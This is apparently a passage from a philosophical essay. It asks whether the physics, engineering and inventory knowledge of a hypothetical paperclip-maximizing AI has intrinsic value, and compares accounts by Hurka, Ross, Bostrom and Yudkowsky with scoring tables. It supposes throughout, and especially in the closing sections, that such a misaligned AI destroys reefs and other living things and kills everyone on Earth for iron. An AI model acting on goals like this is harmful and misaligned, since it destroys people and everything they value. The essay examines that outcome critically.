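The paperclip maker is defined as having no curiosity, but a real misaligned AI might have some. One argument that any very intelligent AI would be curious is that useful knowledge often turns up where nobody expects it. A person who digs up an odd patch of soil just to see what is there may find buried treasure that a machine would miss if it investigated only when it foresaw a benefit.

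Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a machine can learn from such cases without enjoying them. It can notice that oddities sometimes prove valuable, estimate how often, and adopt a policy of always investigating strange noises but investigating strange soil only when digging takes little effort. A chess player protects her pawns because it helps her win, and becoming fond of them would not improve her play. Human curiosity is also a poor guide to what is useful. For most of history people were satisfied with the explanation that an angry god throws lightning, and many students find the real explanation dull.

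This shows that an AI can be intelligent without being curious, but training might still make it curious. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that language models may come to value some useful strategies as ends in themselves, as people did. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo 2025) describes a network that learned to find cheese in small mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the network went to the corner anyway. Similarly, an AI trained on tasks in which learning usually helps might end up wanting to learn even when it doesn't help. Three forecasters gave probabilities of 50, 80 and 50 percent that goals of this kind would be prominent in a future AI. But the category also includes wanting resources and wanting high scores, so the probability of curiosity in particular should be lower.

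Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI with a drive like curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation. It has reason to do so if curiosity is just a habit that helps it reach another goal, such as making paperclips. But Bostrom argues that agents generally have reason to preserve their final goals, so an AI that wants knowledge as an end has reason to keep wanting it.

Some people hope for an AI that seeks truth for its own sake. Elon Musk argued in 2023 that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to destroy humanity, because people are an interesting part of it. The argument is weak, since an AI could find other things more interesting or study people in ways that harm them. A curious AI also might not care about deep truths. Bostrom's examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay, and a machine with that goal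 would want a trivial truth for its own sake. Chandra and colleagues observed that when they asked current agents to propose new problems in physics, the agents concentrated on details that a person might find uninteresting.

### What it would not learn or keep

Without curiosity, the paperclip maker would ignore much of what people study. The habits of an extinct bird or the order in which Plato wrote his dialogues would almost certainly never affect how it made wire. It would want to understand people while they could help or hinder it, but would have little reason to learn more about them afterwards. It might not even remove every inconsistency from its beliefs. Bostrom points out that incoherent degrees of belief can expose an agent to a series of bets that it is sure to lose overall, but an agent that expects no such bets may find that fixing the inconsistencies takes too much effort.

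The AI would also have reason to forget. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its brain. Storing knowledge uses material that could be made into paperclips. A theory that fills a few pages takes almost no storage and might help with some unforeseen problem, so the machine would probably keep it. But it could overwrite last year's furnace temperatures once it had used them to estimate wear. It could also delete its explanation of why a particular furnace cracked once it no longer had any furnaces of that type.

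The theory would also eventually stop being useful. Suppose the machine had turned everything within reach into paperclips except its own computers, and had nothing left to guard against. Its only remaining decision would be whether to turn the computers into paperclips too. Doing so would serve its goal, even though it would destroy everything the machine knew.

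## How each account ranks the AI's physics and engineering

The paperclip maker has a physical theory, the engineering derived from that theory, and an inventory of its parts. It keeps this knowledge until it turns its own computers into paperclips. How much intrinsic value each kind of knowledge has depends on which account of significance we accept.

| Account | Physical theory | Engineering | Inventory |
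|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value | Hardly any of the total | Hardly any of the total | Nearly all of the total |
| Amount of truth | Most, if a law covers all its instances | In between | Most, if an entry covers only what it mentions |
| Human interests | High | Mixed | Almost none |
| The AI's interests | None | None | None |
| Generality | Highest per truth | Moderate per truth | Lowest per truth, with a total that depends on how we sort facts into kinds |
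| Depth | High for range and economy | High for abstraction | Almost none |
| Understanding first | High, if the machine explains things with it | High, if the machine sees why its designs work | Almost none by itself |
| Hybrid theories | None or reduced | None or reduced | None or reduced |

These verdicts depend on the assumption that the machine has beliefs and holds them because of evidence. Otherwise, it registers information as a thermometer does, without knowing anything. The verdicts also depend on the assumption that knowledge can have value in a mind without experiences. If it cannot, and the machine has no experiences, every cell should read "none".

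Philosophers have published a few of the rankings behind the table. For example, Ross ranks general principles above isolated facts, and Hurka, in his second lecture at the University of Oxford, ranks physics above geology in intrinsic generality. Neither was discussing a machine that makes paperclips, so the verdicts in the table apply the accounts to a new case, and the philosophers who hold those accounts might not accept them.

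Suppose the theory has 20 laws, the engineering has a million principles and designs, and the inventory has ten trillion readings. On the equal-value view, the inventory then has more than 99.9999 percent of the value. The machine could nearly double the value of everything it knows by taking each reading again at a point one centimetre away. Anyone who thinks this would hardly improve its knowledge has a reason to reject the equal-value view. The amount-of-truth view can avoid this result, but only by adopting a rule that a law covers its instances.

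If human interests determine significance, physics ranks high because many people wonder why matter behaves as it does. Some also love to know how machines work, though few would care about the layout of one particular mill. If the AI's interests count instead, none of its three stores of knowledge has intrinsic value, because the AI isn't curious about anything. It values them only as means, and over the next hour losing the inventory might hinder it most.

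The AI's physics and engineering differ in depth the way Newton's laws and an engineer's model of a steam turbine do. The laws hold under a wider range of changes, while the engineering leaves out more of the details that make no difference. A few entries in the inventory explain others, as a hot bearing explains why a mill has stopped, but most explain nothing.

On the view that puts understanding first, value lies in the connections between the machine's three stores of knowledge, so the stores are hard to rank separately. The machine connects all three when it uses its theory to see why a furnace cracked. Hybrid theories also treat the stores alike, because the machine doesn't love any of its knowledge. A radical version gives all of that knowledge no value, and a moderate version gives it reduced value.

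### One theory, ten principles and ten thousand facts

We can test the generality row with Hurka's simple scoring, which gives each truth one unit, plus one for every other truth the knower has used it to explain. Suppose the machine has used one theory of matter to explain ten engineering principles, such as how heat spreads through metal. It has used each principle to explain 1,000 separate facts about its furnaces and mills. That makes 10,011 truths.

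| Truths | Unconnected | Connected, every fact counts | Connected, one fact of each kind counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theory | 1 | 10,011 | 61 |
| The ten principles | 10 | 10,010 | 60 |
| The facts | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Total | 10,011 | 30,021 | 171 |

In the last column, the facts fall into 50 kinds, five under each principle, and only the first fact of each kind counts. The five kinds under the principle about heat might be furnace temperatures, cooling times, fuel use, cracks and melting points.

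Connecting the truths roughly triples the score when every fact counts, and nearly triples it when only one of each kind does (from 61 to 171). The way we count facts makes a much larger difference, since it changes the connected total by a factor of about 176. If there are *k* kinds of fact, the facts are worth *k* units, the principles 10 + *k* and the theory 11 + *k*, so

total = 3*k* + 21

The formula does not include the number of facts, so the machine could record a billion times as many furnace temperatures and still score 171. Under a less strict rule, each further fact of the same kind counts half as much as the one before, and the total rises only to about 321.

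The obvious way to score higher is to understand more fields. Ten unrelated fields, each understood in this way, score 1,710. A mind that understood the machine's engineering, the history of Rome, the life of a coral reef and seven other subjects would therefore have ten times as much of this value as the machine.

However, the machine's single field would also score 1,710 if we sorted its facts into 563 kinds instead of 50, which we could do by treating each furnace design as a separate topic. To say that ten fields are better than one, we have to judge that the temperatures of two differently designed furnaces are more alike than a fact about a furnace and a fact about a reef. Nearly everyone would agree, but the scoring depends on that judgement and so cannot support it.

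The scoring is even less helpful for ranking the stores against one another. When every fact counts, the theory, the principles and the facts score almost exactly the same, even though Hurka assigns all the extra value to the truths that explain others. He also allows assigning it to the truths explained, which would make the theory worth 1 unit, the principles 20 and the facts 30,000. Intrinsic generality would favour the theory, because the theory covers all matter, but Hurka says he isn't certain how much weight intrinsic generality has.

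It is also unclear how many minds to count. Hurka says that the new knowledge produced by research is better when many people have it. If the paperclip maker put a separate mind in each of a million mills, and each mind understood the whole field, they would together score 171 million, which looks like an easy way to outscore humanity. Refusing to count the copies, on the ground that a second mind with the same knowledge adds nothing, would imply that a student who comes to understand what her teacher already understands adds nothing either, which is hard to believe. A defender of Hurka could say that the student's knowledge makes her own life better, whereas it is doubtful that a mill's controller has a life that can go well.

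### Deep understanding or valueless detail

Someone who admires the machine's knowledge can point out that making paperclips on a large scale requires a great deal of learning. The machine has to understand how stars work to turn their hydrogen into iron. It also needs to know the geology of thousands of planets, the chemistry of their ores, the theory of computation and perhaps the strategy of dealing with rivals. These ordinarily count as different fields, and one physical theory would help to explain many of them. The machine's knowledge might then have more of what Ross called system than any human's.

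The opposing argument is that almost everything the machine later learns is repetitive. In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who altered his own mind to enjoy carving table legs and has made 162,329 of them. Yudkowsky objects that the character learns nothing from the last leg that he had not learned from the others. By contrast, a person solving her first Rubik's Cube can learn the idea of a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest in place. She learns much less from a larger cube because she already has the idea.

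This suggests a way to sort truths into kinds, which Hurka leaves to judgement. Two truths would belong to the same kind if someone who had learned from one would learn nothing more from the other. Yudkowsky applies a similar test when he imagines collecting everything people have ever learned and keeping only one copy of each lesson. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he describes something as novel, to a first approximation, if it has a learnable element that earlier insights do not cover. The test rightly puts the furnace temperatures in one kind, even though no one could have predicted the exact figure in each entry.

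One difficulty is that what counts as a new lesson depends on the learner. Yudkowsky jokes that the carver could solve his problem by becoming so bad at generalizing that every table leg was a new challenge. If kinds depended on what each learner found new, a stupid machine's inventory would contain more kinds than a clever machine's, and so be worth more. We can avoid this by asking what a very good learner would find new. But a very good learner might see that two fields we consider different teach the same lesson, and then the ten fields would count as fewer than ten kinds.

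A reader who commented on *Complex Novelty* raised a different objection. If the carver has a complete theory of table legs and then finds something crawling in the 89,402nd, he has to revise his theory, so the repetition was not useless. This is a fair point about a machine with trillions of furnaces, which will encounter failures too rare for any human engineer to have seen. A few entries in its inventory would teach it something new, but the many that record nothing unusual would not.

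How long the AI keeps seeking new things also matters. *In Praise of Boredom*, by Yudkowsky, argues that people want steady novelty, while most goals would lead an AI to spend most of its time repeating the best thing it had found and only occasionally try an alternative. A possible reply is that exploration helps with almost any goal, so a good maximizer will explore a lot. Both claims are plausible, and they are compatible if the AI explores first and then repeats the best thing it found, as the mind that wants the tastiest possible cheesecake does.

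So "deep understanding" fairly describes the theory, and the engineering wherever the machine has used the theory to explain it. "Valueless detail" fairly describes nearly every later entry in the inventory, if "valueless" means adding almost nothing. The detail makes the physics worse only on an averaging view. The two sides differ in how much they expect the machine to explain and whether they expect it to keep the explanations. If it only calculates and predicts, even its varied knowledge remains unconnected, and the example above scores 61 instead of 171.

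### Whether deep discoveries run out

If only one fact of each kind counts, the machine could make up for its narrow interests by finding deeper theories, but it would need 22 of them, each explaining everything below it, to outscore ten fields understood in the original way. The first would explain the whole field, including the old theory, and add 62 units. The second would add 63, and so on. Nobody knows whether physics has that many further levels, or any at all.

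In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers a future where people have solved nearly all their practical problems. According to *Book Review*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the book, he assumes that all worthwhile science is finished, or that what remains needs something like a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way. Bostrom suggests that the supply of profound truths within human reach may be limited, whereas people can always make another cup of tea. He expects objective interestingness to peak around the time people develop superintelligent machines and then decline, because the most important discoveries may already have been made.

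Yudkowsky is more hopeful. He thinks that some insights are out of reach until a mind has had earlier ones, and that others require a larger or better-designed mind, so growing more intelligent opens up new problems faster than it uses up old ones. He supports this with the Busy Beaver numbers. Each is the longest time that any simple computing machine with a given number of internal states can run before it stops, starting from a blank tape. The numbers for one to five states are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870, and no single program can compute the number for every number of states. Yudkowsky takes this to suggest an endless series of insights that no summary of the earlier ones contains, but he calls the argument inconclusive.

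The series may also not be deep. Yudkowsky anticipates the complaint that nobody would want to spend eternity on slightly larger machines, and one of his readers could not see how solving another random mathematical problem is better than carving another table leg. The Busy Beaver numbers are good evidence that there will always be something new to discover in mathematics, but not that what remains will be as significant as the laws of motion. They are even weaker evidence about fundamental physics, which might consist of only a few laws.

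If deep discoveries run out, the knowledge they produced keeps its value. A student who learned a finished theory of physics would understand the world as well as its discoverers did, though she would have nothing fundamental left to find. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom suggests that people with very long lives might save some mysteries for later, apparently so that they can still enjoy discovering them. Someone who cares only about knowing has no reason to wait, and neither does the paperclip maker, which gets no pleasure from discovery and wants each useful law as early as possible.

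The machine would stop studying physics when further laws ceased to be useful, whether or not any were left to discover, so exhausting physics matters less to it than one might expect. A mind that loved knowledge could turn from timeless laws to things that keep changing, which Bostrom thinks gives it a better prospect of never running out of material. He compares life in a stagnant future to a kaleidoscope, in which fixed rules produce endless new patterns, but a galaxy full of identical paperclips would have few patterns to study.

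### History, living things and cultures

Suppose humans and their successors would have come to understand ten fields, but the machine understands only the one that helps it make wire. By the scoring above, the world loses 1,539 of 1,710 units, or 90 percent. The exact figure is arbitrary because we chose the number of fields, but the example shows how a mind with excellent physics could still lack most of the knowledge worth having. Understanding how a language lost its word endings or how a court's ruling changed a country may involve no general laws, yet it can connect many truths.

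The machine's theory doesn't already cover these subjects, even though languages and courts consist of matter. The laws of physics don't determine which languages people spoke or which animals evolved. To explain such things, the machine would also need the particular facts, which it has no reason to collect. If it did collect them, and its theory helped to explain everything in all ten fields, the total would rise from 1,710 to 2,259. A unified physics makes the other subjects more worth studying, because it is more illuminating when it has varied things to explain.

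The machine might start with much of this knowledge, learned from human writing, and it might keep the texts. A hundred million books of about a megabyte each would fit on a few hard drives weighing a few kilograms, so turning the drives into paperclips would yield only a few thousand. A machine that expects to make 10<sup>44</sup> paperclips would keep the library if it saw even a tiny chance of using it, perhaps to predict an alien civilization. But a library that nobody consults has no more value in itself than the unread book, because the history of Rome could survive on a drive without anyone understanding it.

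Neglecting a subject is also less harmful than destroying it. If the machine ignored a coral reef, someone could still study it later. If it turned the reef into scaffolding, most of the evidence would be gone, along with whatever the reef would have become. Nobody could ever discover most of the truths about how the reef lived, though they would still be true. A machine that spread through the galaxy would do this to every living thing it met, unless it saw a use for them.

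Some accounts do not count this as a loss of intrinsic value. On the equal-value view, the AI could make up for forgetting a trillion truths about human history by measuring a trillion more bolts. If only the AI's interests matter, it has lost nothing significant, because it was never curious about history. I think most people will regard these results as evidence against both accounts, especially the first, since it treats the bolts as a complete substitute for the history.

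On the human-interests account, the loss is severe, provided our present interests still matter after we are gone. Hurka suggests that self-knowledge, including knowledge of one's own species, has special value. If so, the machine could learn every fact about human beings and still not replace what people lost, because it would not be learning about itself.

### The worth of such a future

Most writing about the value of a future under a misaligned AI is not about knowledge. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky makes the best-known claim, that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". His reason is that human values have several dimensions, and losing just one can make everything else worthless. His examples are boredom, contact with reality, and consciousness. Without boredom, a civilization might replay one excellent experience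 for ever.

All three examples bear on knowledge. The paperclip maker does not get bored, so it does not seek variety, and it may lack consciousness. But it has plenty of contact with reality, since it could not build mines and mills across a galaxy while being wrong about rock and metal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series on otherness and control in the age of AI, quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that "reality hits back" at predictions based on a wrong belief, but nothing similar corrects a goal. Accurate physics is therefore one of the few things people value that a powerful AI would probably have whatever its goals.

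This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who says "almost nothing" rather than "nothing". If knowledge has value in proportion to its kinds, the machine's physics could have real value and still be a tiny fraction of what a better future would contain. Yudkowsky and Hurka disagree about how goods combine. Hurka treats knowledge as a separate good that adds value even when other goods are missing. On Yudkowsky's view, the absence of variety or consciousness can cancel the value the physics would have added. The example of the joyless achiever supports Hurka's view when pleasure is missing, but it does not settle what happens when consciousness is missing too.

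Carlsmith doubts that value is fragile in general. He cites Katja Grace, another writer on AI, who has pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways for values to differ, and says some of his own friends would accept a future of repeated bliss or of experience machines. If such differences are enough to make a future worthless, many people's ideals would be nearly worthless by one another's standards. That is a good reason to be wary of the general claim, but it gives little reason to think the paperclip maker's future has value, because its goal isn't close to anyone's ideal. *Why No Interesting Unaligned Singularity?* raises the more hopeful possibility of a near miss, in which an AI's goals preserve some of what people care about and lose the rest. An AI that kept human curiosity might go on studying reefs and languages even if it didn't care about the people who once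 studied them.

Even a very high score for knowledge would not make the paperclip maker's future good overall. That future lacks two other goods on Ross's list, virtue and justice, and perhaps a third, pleasure. Hurka, who also counts achievement as a good, says scientific research can be good in three ways: it can yield knowledge, be a difficult achievement, and express a love of knowledge. The machine's research is good in the first two ways but not the third. But if the machine kills everyone on Earth for their iron, the deaths count against its future on any of these lists, and no plausible value for a theory of matter would make up for them.
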